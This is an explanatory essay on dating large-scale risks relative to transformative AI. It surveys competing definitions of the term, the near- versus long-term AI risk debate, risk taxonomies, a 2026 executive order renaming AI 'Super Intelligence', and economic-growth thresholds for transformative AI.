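# Transformative AI as a reference point for dating risks

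## What does it mean to date a risk by transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that causes a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some people who study large-scale risks use it as a reference point, much as people say a house was built "before the war". They place a danger before transformative AI, during the transition, or after it, rather than in a period such as the 2030s. The resulting labels, such as "near", "mid", "pre-transformation" and "post-transformation", refer to stages.

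A war works well as a reference point because it has already happened and everyone knows which war the speaker means. Transformative AI is a forecast event, and people disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as its arrival. Both disagreements affect what a stage label means.

Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a field that aims to build machines with human-like characteristics, including perception, planning, reasoning and learning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI whose intelligence significantly exceeds that of humans. AGI and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. A system much narrower than AGI would be transformative if it remade the economy, while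 an AGI that was never used outside the laboratory would not be. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, puts terms that focus on societal impact in a separate category.

### Calendar years and events

An analyst can date a risk in calendar years or relative to an event. A calendar date such as "AI-designed pathogens, 2028 to 2035" is easy to check and fits the way governments plan and budget, but it depends on an implicit forecast of AI progress.

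Suppose that one analyst expects transformative AI in 2030 and another expects it in 2050. Both think that AI will make dangerous pathogens much easier to design a few years before the transition, and that defences will catch up a few years after it. They will disagree about how large the risk is in 2035, because that is five years after the transition for one and fifteen years before it for the other. But they will agree about the risk in the last years before transformative AI. Dating the risk relative to transformative AI therefore separates disagreement about pathogens from disagreement about when the transition will happen.

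Arguments about the year in which advanced AI will arrive are hard to settle. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) collected several surveys of AI researchers about when they expected AI with human or superhuman capacity. The estimates spanned many decades, and some were quite soon. Baum also doubted that the respondents were experts on that question, and suggested that there may be no experts on it. Those surveys are old now, and they were about what AI could do rather than whether it would transform society, but they show why a risk analyst might prefer not to make every other judgement depend on a date.

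Dating by an event does not remove disagreements about timing when a danger builds up year by year. If a disaster has a constant chance *h* of happening in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in a stage lasting *L* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*L*. An annual chance of 0.5% comes to about 1.5% over a three-year stage and about 14% over a thirty-year stage. Two analysts who agree about the annual danger would then give the same stage very different scores, only because they disagree about how long it lasts.

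If the worry is that people will lose control of the first very powerful AI systems, the total risk at that stage depends much less on whether those systems arrive in 2030 or 2050. Dating risks relative to transformative AI therefore suits risks driven by AI progress, while calendar dates suit risks that arise independently of it, such as asteroid impacts or natural pandemics. Many risks lie in between. Engineered pandemics, for example, depend partly on AI and partly on how many years the means to create them are in circulation.

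### A four-stage scheme

One published scheme, from an experimental reference site on long-term risks, uses four stages. The site is linked to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small research group. Language models wrote its text under the direction of one researcher, who has warned readers that uncited figures may well be the model's guesses. The scheme illustrates the method clearly, but its numbers should not be treated as evidence.

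The near stage is the time close to the present, when the state of the world is fairly well known. The mid stage runs from the end of the near stage to transformative AI. Together, these two stages make up the pre-transformation period. Transformative AI itself comes next, followed by the post-transformation stage, which has no end. Giving the transition its own column means treating it as a period rather than an instant. That seems sensible, since the industrial revolution took generations and a scheme with only "before" and "after" would leave out the years of upheaval.

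The scheme scores each kind of risk at each of these stages. Three rows of its illustrative grid follow.

| Kind of risk | Near | Mid | Transformative AI | Post-transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Misaligned AI | 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Authoritarian rule | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Misaligned AI here means AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The scores are examples of how someone might fill in the grid, not estimates.

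The score for biological risk climbs from 4 in the near stage to 7 in the mid stage and 8 during the transition, then falls to 5 afterwards. Misaligned AI starts lowest of the three, at 2, peaks at 10 during the transition and stays high afterwards. Authoritarian rule rises at every step and ends at 9. The ranking therefore changes from stage to stage. Biological risk and authoritarian rule tie for first place in the near stage, biological risk leads in the mid stage, misaligned AI leads during the transition, and authoritarian rule leads after it. A list with one score per risk would hide these changes, which would matter to someone deciding what to work on.

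The grid will probably stay an illustration. In June 2026 the institute announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would do no new research because its founder was leaving for Google DeepMind. The reference site is not among the projects the founder promised to keep running.

The near stage ends a fixed time after today's date, and the mid stage covers whatever time remains between then and transformative AI. If the near stage lasts three years and an analyst expects transformative AI at the start of 2035, then at the start of 2027 the near stage runs to 2030 and the mid stage covers the next five years. By the start of 2030, the mid stage has shrunk to two years, and from 2032 on there is none. A colleague who expects transformative AI in 2029 has no mid stage even in 2027. A risk can therefore pass from "mid" to "near" without anyone learning anything new about it, which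 is one reason to print the date of writing beside the label.

### Other clocks in lists of AI risks

Lists of AI risks often have a column for time, but its meaning varies. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, uses both years and events. It sorts eight military technologies that AI could enhance into three bands. It classes bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term because AI contributes to them largely through software and the barriers to their spread are falling. Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and control, and faster weapons research are intermediate, meaning "more than 5 years out", because militaries are slow to develop and buy equipment. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons are long-term.

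The long-term band is defined differently. Its weapons face manufacturing and physical barriers that might be overcome once broadly capable transformative AI is widely used and technology in general advances faster. One boundary is therefore a number of years, and the other is, at least tentatively, an event. If that event came early, an orbital weapon could count as a long-term risk even though it was less than five years away.

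Elsewhere in the report, Martin separates the two kinds of date. He asks nine questions about each technology, including whether direct forecasts place the necessary AI capability in the near future, whatever else happens, and whether that capability should arrive before "general TAI" (transformative AI). Molecular nanotechnology scores poorly on the second of these because people tend to associate it with advanced AGI, a judgement that can be made without estimating a year. "General TAI" here is closer to AGI than to transformative AI as defined above, since the test is whether the AI that produces a technology must be general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a short summary of the report, concludes from order alone that near-term governance matters, because many of the most dangerous capabilities might come before full transformative AI.

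The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead dates risks by stages in the life of a single AI system. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) drew 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and coded them by cause, intent and timing. A coding error that leaves a model open to attack is a pre-deployment risk, and criminal misuse of a finished model is a post-deployment one. The paper placed 13% of risks before deployment, 62% after it and 25% under "other", which includes risks spanning both stages, such as the energy that generative models consume. It adapted the split from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which did not define deployment, and took the word to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. The database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to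 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and uses the same timing categories.

Deployment is a separate reference point for each model, so a chatbot that helps a swindler this year and a superintelligence that seizes power decades from now would both produce post-deployment risks. If the transformation is still to come, the harms of today's chatbots are post-deployment but pre-transformation, which makes the two uses of "pre" and "post" easy to confuse. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as it was presented in the original source, so the 62% reflects what people who classify AI risks write about, not how dangerous those risks are.

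### The dispute over near-term and long-term AI

For years, people usually labelled AI risks "near-term" or "long-term", and they disagreed about which deserved attention. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists wanted to focus on existing AI and its immediate successors, with concerns such as biased algorithms, privacy and self-driving car accidents, while futurists wanted to focus on AI that might one day match or exceed human intelligence. Some presentists called the futurists' worries a distraction from real problems, and some futurists replied that their problems were far more important than anything else. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum proposed that the two sides reconcile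 around their shared interest in AI.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the words themselves were part of the trouble. They compared how different writers had defined the pair and found four distinctions running together:

- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future
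- certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate
- extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to put very large ones first

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a writer could switch between them within one definition. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by timing, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise, or become much more serious, when AI is far more advanced. A problem that first appears in ten years, with AI no better than today's, fits neither definition.

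The confusion has affected actual arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with survey evidence that experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now. In the terms used here, Bostrom had made a claim about what might follow the arrival of superhuman AI, and Etzioni answered it with a claim about when that would happen.

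Prunkl and Whittlestone also worried that a two-way split leaves out some questions. For example, injustices that result from today's algorithms might lead to inequality that lasts for generations. This would be a long-term impact of near-term capabilities, and neither camp had much reason to study it. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to say which distinction they meant and to treat it as a spectrum. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, summarising their paper, described the divide as artificial and as a sore point that hindered collaboration.

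*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to neglected "mid-term effects", in which AI might transform people and societies while staying mostly under human control. Baum's 2020 paper on medium-term AI took up the idea and listed six ways to separate near, medium and long term: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. The paper uses two of them, defining near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and used, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI falls between the two.

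Because the near term is defined by feasibility and the long term by capability, these periods need not match the calendar, as Baum acknowledged. The B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the US Air Force plans to fly it through the 2050s. If it were fitted with algorithms from 2020, it would still be carrying near-term AI thirty years later. Long-term AI could appear before then, within 25 years, if the earliest forecasts were right. Baum also said that all three terms were relative to the time of writing, 2019 to 2020, and would shift later.

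The idea of a medium term was partly meant to find common ground between presentists and futurists. Baum hypothesized that an intermediate period matters by the standards of both camps. Autonomous weapons support this hypothesis. A central objection to them was that the AI of 2020 could not reliably tell combatants from civilians. Medium-term AI might be able to, which gives presentists a reason to look ahead. The same weapons could also feed an arms race towards more advanced AI, which concerns futurists. But Baum also allowed for a "dead zone", a period too obscure to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. A dead zone is more likely if the medium term is long. If AGI were 500 years away, presentists would hardly care about the centuries in between.

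### What an event-based scheme was meant to improve

Like Baum's scheme, the four-stage scheme begins from the present, ends the middle period with an event, and lets the length of that period depend on when the event comes. Its creator had complained that the usual concepts for thinking about long-term risk were disorganised, and hoped for a few well-made sets of concepts that many people could accept. The scheme improves on the old pair of labels in some ways. It replaces "long-term" with a position before, during or after a named event, so a risk no longer has to be called "long-term" when AI is forecast to arrive soon. It also separates timing from severity. "Long-term" tended to suggest "catastrophic", but a grid can show a severe risk in the near column or a mild one in the last. Each kind of risk also has a score at every stage, so nobody has to class authoritarian rule as either near-term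 or long-term.

It helps less with the distinction between capabilities and impacts. The harm from a risk may come long after its cause. A government that uses AI surveillance to entrench itself in the mid stage might do most of its damage after the transformation, and an analyst could reasonably score the danger in either column. The grid gives useful comparisons only if everyone who fills it in dates risks the same way, either by when people could still prevent them or by when the harm occurs.

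Choosing the event is also difficult. Baum decided against defining long-term AI by its "large and transformative effects" because the phrase was vague and the AI systems of 2020 arguably met the description already. Human-level intelligence seemed a clearer boundary. The four-stage scheme, however, uses transformative effects as its boundary, so its labels can only be as precise as its users' definition of "transformative".

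## How has transformative AI been defined?

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog post for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation was planning to prioritise the risks of advanced AI, and Karnofsky wanted to explain which kind of AI it had in mind. Other writers soon adopted the term "transformative AI", some with a different threshold.

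### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky offered the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition. Because it left a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed one, under which AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually come to regard that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
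- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Under the science condition, AI might change the world through something it invents, such as a cheap source of energy, whereas under the last condition the technology that changes the world is itself a form of AI. Karnofsky required that AI be able to do the science unaided so as to draw a clear line between such systems and the AI of 2016. He thought that in practice human scientists might work alongside it, and that together they might make even faster progress.

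The jobs condition refers to the work of a particular year, so the threshold doesn't change when people move into new occupations. It is also the only condition that AI could meet without any transition taking place, because it concerns what AI can do and at what price. The science condition may be confirmed only long after AI has met it. For example, if AI designed a cheap fusion reactor in 2032 and fusion power had remade civilisation by 2060, the AI of 2032 would have been transformative, but nobody could have confirmed it in 2032.

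Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. If AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 at a competitive price, but laws and public distrust kept it out of nearly all workplaces, it would meet the detailed definition but not the rough one. If AI could not replace scientists but helped them enough that they discovered the cheap energy source decades early, and the world changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution, it would meet the rough definition. It would arguably fail all three conditions of the detailed one, because it needed the scientists, could not do most jobs, and led to a technology that was not built around AI.

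He described even the detailed version as "far from precise". He meant it partly to help people imagine how they would judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived, so two people could apply it conscientiously and give different dates.

### Why define AI by its effects?

Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by how many people they affected and how deeply. In US policy, it had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky thought it worth asking whether anything in the field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He left aside debates about whether a machine would have consciousness or emotions like a person's, because they did not matter for that purpose.

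Karnofsky also wanted a broader term than superintelligence, AGI or "high-level machine intelligence", a phrase used in surveys of AI researchers for AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He thought all three would probably meet his jobs condition, but he wanted to include narrower systems too. For example, AI might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities.

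Including such systems affected Karnofsky's forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said it was important to this view that there were many possible paths, not all of which required reproducing most of what human brains do. More possible paths make early arrival more likely, so quoting his figure as a forecast of AGI overstates his claim. Someone who dates risks by AGI would also expect a longer "pre" period than someone who dates them by transformative AI in his sense.

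*Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) also favors defining AI by its effects. It recommends "transformative AI" over AGI, human-level intelligence and superintelligence because the term assumes less about the characteristics AI must have to change society. The drawback is that an AI system's effects depend on what people do with it, so examining the system alone cannot settle whether it is transformative.

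### How large a change?

Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, later wrote a short note to clarify the rough definition, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He said that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work, and he suspected that this was partly because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution". The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's threshold, but people who use it typically mean a much smaller change.

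To show how large a change he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than in association with any other event, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, and the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" implied by talk of a fourth. The charts could not show the agricultural revolution, which mostly happened before recorded history.

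In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) describe Muehlhauser's earlier work as measuring physical health, economic well-being, energy capture and technological empowerment, among other things. They made a similar chart of economic output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years. Both curves turn sharply upwards around the industrial revolution. The chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, so the bend means that the growth rate rose.

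These charts exclude electricity, mass production and the internet, which all changed daily life but did not bend the curves in the same way. But the charts show only one enormous change and don't set a minimum size for the next. If AI doubled life expectancy and left economic growth unchanged, or the reverse, the charts would not be enough to determine whether the change was "comparable".

Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036, twenty years after Karnofsky's post. Muehlhauser also clarified that the organisation did not necessarily expect the full impact by then, only a decent chance that it would be more or less locked in. On this reading, AI could count as transformative before most of the transformation had happened, which is in tension with defining transformative AI by its effects.

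### Rival wordings

Several other definitions appeared in 2018 and 2019, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared three of them with Karnofsky's. Allan Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Michael Horowitz used the term for AI that can do more than a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe used it for advanced systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution.

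Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found all four definitions ambiguous. They asked what would count as a radical change, and what lies between playing a video game and superintelligence. Even the two definitions that mention the industrial revolution left them unsure what a comparable change would be.

The definitions also differ in ways that would change the date at which AI counts as transformative. Horowitz defines transformative AI by its abilities, which must go beyond a narrow task but fall short of superintelligence. Chatbots that could write essays, translate and fix computer code already met this definition by the early 2020s. It excludes superintelligence, which most people would consider the clearest case of transformative AI. Dafoe's definition requires only that AI *could* lead to radical changes, so an unreleased system in a laboratory might qualify, whereas Karnofsky's rough definition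 requires the transition to take place.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, introduced another threshold, which is met when AI significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This resembles Karnofsky's jobs condition, but he asked only whether AI could do the work at a similar cost, while the survey requires AI to have replaced the workers, which could happen years later.

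### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought much of the confusion came from using one word for changes of very different sizes. To distinguish these changes, they drew on the history of technology and identified three properties that a change in society may have.

A change is *practically irreversible* if no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. For instance, removing electricity from society today would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and trade depend on it. A change is *broad* if it affects many aspects of life. Electricity was broad, whereas nuclear weapons mainly changed warfare and international relations. A change is *extreme* if it is very large for its period, as the industrial revolution was.

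Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treated practical irreversibility as essential to any transformation and used the other properties to define three levels.

| Level | Kind of change | Historical analogue | Possible route for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Wider use of AI surveillance or drone swarms |
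| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible and broad | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Much larger language models, or automated decision-making learned from existing data |
| Radically transformative AI | Practically irreversible, broad and extreme | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

Economists call technologies such as electricity and the steam engine general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and end up with many uses and spillover effects. A pervasive rise in economic productivity would be one sign that AI had reached the middle level. The top level would require radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that people had thought practically irreversible.

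Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology had ever caused a change as large as the top level describes, and even the steam engine's role in the industrial revolution is disputed. They suggested that AI might be unusual because it is an underlying method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

They defined each level by AI's *potential* to lead to the change, because nobody can be certain beforehand how a system will affect society. They did not claim that AI must reach the levels in order, and they left open whether reaching a lower level would give warning of a higher one.

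Because the framework requires change to be irreversible, its levels do not measure how bad an outcome is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone excluded racial and gender bias in AI systems, reasoning that society's considerable progress against such problems over the past century suggests they are reversible to a significant degree. A biased system used by every employer in a country could therefore do great damage without making AI even narrowly transformative.

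Some placements are also open to dispute. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are examples of the lowest level here, but Karnofsky named both as technologies that might drive a transition as large as the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledged that the effects could be much wider than they had suggested if surveillance produced a robust authoritarianism or autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers.

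### One phrase, two thresholds

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's framework separates three sizes of change and uses "transformative AI" for the middle one, meaning AI that could change society about as much as electricity did. Karnofsky's threshold corresponds to their top level, "radically transformative AI." They knew this, and had quoted his definition to show how far it exceeded ordinary talk about AI transforming society. But a reader who sees "transformative AI" without a definition in someone else's work cannot tell which threshold the writer means.

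Suppose that AI spreads through the economy as electricity did and reaches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level in 2030, and that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution follows in 2045. A pandemic in 2038 that began with an AI-designed virus would then come after transformative AI by their definition but before it by Karnofsky's. Two analysts using different definitions could therefore place the pandemic in different stages even if they agreed on every fact about it.

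The two thresholds can appear in the same definition. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, quoted Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level and then offered its own definition: AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The group said it was using the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. But electricity also brought about broad, irreversible changes, and the definition requires only that the changes be "significant", whereas the top level requires extreme change. Someone applying the definition as written would probably declare AI transformative sooner than someone applying the benchmarks.

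Convergence Analysis improved on the earlier framework in one respect, because its definition requires AI to cause changes, not just have the potential to. The group also suggested that these changes might come from AI automating a large fraction of current tasks, and warned that the creation, deployment and social effects of transformative AI could come at different times.

Another definition includes potential danger among the effects that make AI transformative. *Components of Strategic Clarity*, part of a draft report on the long-term governance of AI, defines transformative AI as systems with extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term course, including disruption comparable to the industrial revolution, "and/or potential existential risk". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition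 would be a poor basis for dating risks, though it may suit someone deciding which systems to govern. Any AI with effects extreme enough to threaten human survival would be transformative by definition, so no such danger from AI could come before transformative AI. An analyst therefore could not use the definition to ask whether narrower systems might cause a catastrophe first.

### From effects back to abilities

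In 2021 Karnofsky wrote a series of blog posts about why this might be the most important century in history. Convergence Analysis quotes him as defining transformative AI there as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which is even looser than his rough 2016 definition. But he built much of his argument on a narrower idea, which he called PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

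PASTA builds on the 2016 science condition. That condition tied AI to a particular technology that people would later credit with a transition, whereas PASTA requires only the ability to automate research. It could therefore, in principle, be dated before any of its inventions had changed the world. But the definition leaves out other routes to a transition, such as AI that takes over most ordinary work without advancing science very much.

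This moves the definition into a different group in Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI. In 2023, Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them by whether they describe a system's form (as "strong AI" does), the technical path by which someone might build it, its effects on society, or a critical capability. Transformative AI is in the group for effects on society, while automated science and technology is in the group for critical capabilities, alongside terms for AI that can conduct AI research or copy itself.

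Maas found advantages in both groups. Terms for social effects let people learn from historical precedents and avoid arguments about which technical approach will succeed. Their main weakness is that people may be able to apply them only after AI has spread through the economy, which makes them less suitable for regulation. Terms for critical capabilities can help people identify a danger before the harm is done, but the number of these terms grows quickly, and experts still disagree about how to test for many of the capabilities. A risk analyst faces the same choice, since a reference point that people can recognise only years later is of little use for working out the current stage.

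Maas distinguished three purposes that a definition may serve: building AI, studying its effects on society, and regulating it. He did not look for a single correct definition. Karnofsky's rough definition suited a foundation deciding whether a subject was important enough to fund. It did not have to identify the particular year the transition would begin, because a grant can be worthwhile whether that is 2035 or 2045.

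### Threshold words in public use

Outside this small literature, "transformative" has rarely meant a change that large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave several examples from 2018. The consulting firm Deloitte published a report on how AI "is transforming the financial ecosystem", the Brookings Institution published one on how AI was transforming the world, and the White House announced that AI was quickly transforming American life and business. If AI counted as transformative by those descriptions, the pre-transformation period would have ended before ChatGPT was released.

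The difference could have legal consequences. The Institute for Law & AI review warned that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a law about "transformative AI" might not apply to the systems that specialists had in mind. Defining the term with a numerical threshold reduces this risk, but the threshold can go out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", and computers improved so quickly that officials had to raise the threshold six times within a decade.

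"Superintelligence" is a recent and more drastic example. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump had been promoting the name for about a week, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already pointed out that it was "an existing term of art". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order cited no consultation except a social media poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

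The order gave "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. This set no new threshold, and an email spam filter fits the description. Lawyers at the firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order changed the government's terminology without changing which technologies federal law covers. It left existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. It also called for the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new definition for Congress, so the meaning may change again.

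Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the stated reason for the new name was to reflect the "transformative capabilities" of these technologies. The order therefore applied both threshold terms, "superintelligence" and "transformative", to AI that already existed.

Not everyone adopted the new term. Giella found a State Department web page that called an initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but still used "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, defended the older meaning of superintelligence, under which a system has to reach a high level of capability to qualify. He predicted that Congress would reserve the term for the most advanced language models, if they were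 close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or had reached it.

In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Congress to ban superintelligence while the executive branch was using almost the same word for every kind of AI. Under the order's definition, the ban would cover spam filters. A federal report that used this definition and placed a risk "before Super Intelligence" would not usefully date the risk, because computers were making predictions and recommendations decades ago.

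## Can economic growth show that AI has become transformative?

Statisticians already measure economic output, so a growth rate is an obvious way to put a number on Karnofsky's phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution". *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) offered the best-known version. In this draft report, which tried to estimate when someone might develop transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, adapted his comparison into a rate of growth.

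### The tenfold test

Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. By Cotra's rough figures, it grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, software is transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. Cotra put normal growth at 2% to 3% a year, so the threshold is 20% to 30%.

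Output that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 |

Output doubles about every 23 years at 3% annual growth, and would double in under three years at 30%. Cotra called 30% growth a very extreme standard, and noted that most economists thought even 6% implausible in this century.

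The multiplier of ten is uncertain because nobody measured world output in the seventeenth century. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a discussion of his essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quoted a series that put world economic growth at 0.12% a year from 1600 to 1650 and 0.40% a year from 1650 to 1700. Growth of 1% is about eight times the first rate but only two and a half times the second. With a multiplier of two and a half, growth of 5% to 7.5% today would match the acceleration of the industrial revolution.

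### Growth that need not happen

Because of its clause about profitable use, Cotra's definition can date transformative AI to before firms widely adopt it. Suppose that in 2031 a company finishes an AI system that could run most offices, laboratories and factories. Firms take years to reorganise around it, and world growth stays near 4% until 2036. If full use of the system would have pushed growth above 20%, the definition dates transformative AI to 2031. This resembles Muehlhauser's idea of a locked-in impact, since the impact of the industrial revolution may have been locked in by 1810.

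Nobody can observe growth in a hypothetical economy, so an evaluator in 2031 would have to estimate which uses of the system would be profitable and how fast output would grow if all of them went ahead. "Profitable" is also ambiguous, so two evaluators could agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it is transformative. If safety rules make an AI doctor too expensive to run, one might exclude it because it is unprofitable, while the other might include it because it would be profitable under different rules.

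People who restate the definition sometimes drop the clause. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes transformative AI in Cotra's sense as AI that "drives" world output to grow by about 20% to 30% a year. Under that wording, the system in the example becomes transformative only when growth takes off, which might happen in 2037 or never.

Cotra forecast the earlier of these dates. She used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. According to a summary of the report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the results were a 47% chance before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra chose 2050 as her median. Her median is therefore not the year in which she expected 20% growth. The summary's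 author suspected that she would have used the same biological comparisons with a somewhat different definition.

### Is growth that fast possible?

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, wanted to know whether economics gave any reason to dismiss her forecast. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year and asked whether it could happen by 2100.

In the most technologically advanced countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth in world output has accelerated. In the data Davidson used, it first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold rise took much less time than the first, and a naive extrapolation puts growth of 30% a year only a few decades away.

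A simple model of this kind of acceleration has output *Y* growing at a rate proportional to *Y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant. If *b* is greater than zero, each doubling of output takes less time than the last, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. When Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve of this type to the long-run data, that date was 2047. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so growth must depart from the curve at some point, and the data cannot show whether that would happen before growth reached 30%.

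Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could substitute very effectively for human labour might restore it, because extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

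Adding machines to an ordinary economy brings smaller and smaller gains, because eventually there are too few workers to run them. That limit disappears if machines can also do the workers' jobs. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate.

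The word "fully" matters a great deal here. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises an argument by the economist Ben Jones that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. Suppose clinical trials take up 10% of the time needed to develop a drug. If AI cut the other 90% to nothing, development would become ten times as fast, but it could get no faster unless the trials did. Gains of that kind could make the world far richer without meeting Cotra's test, because a tenfold rise in output over thirty years is growth of only 8% a year.

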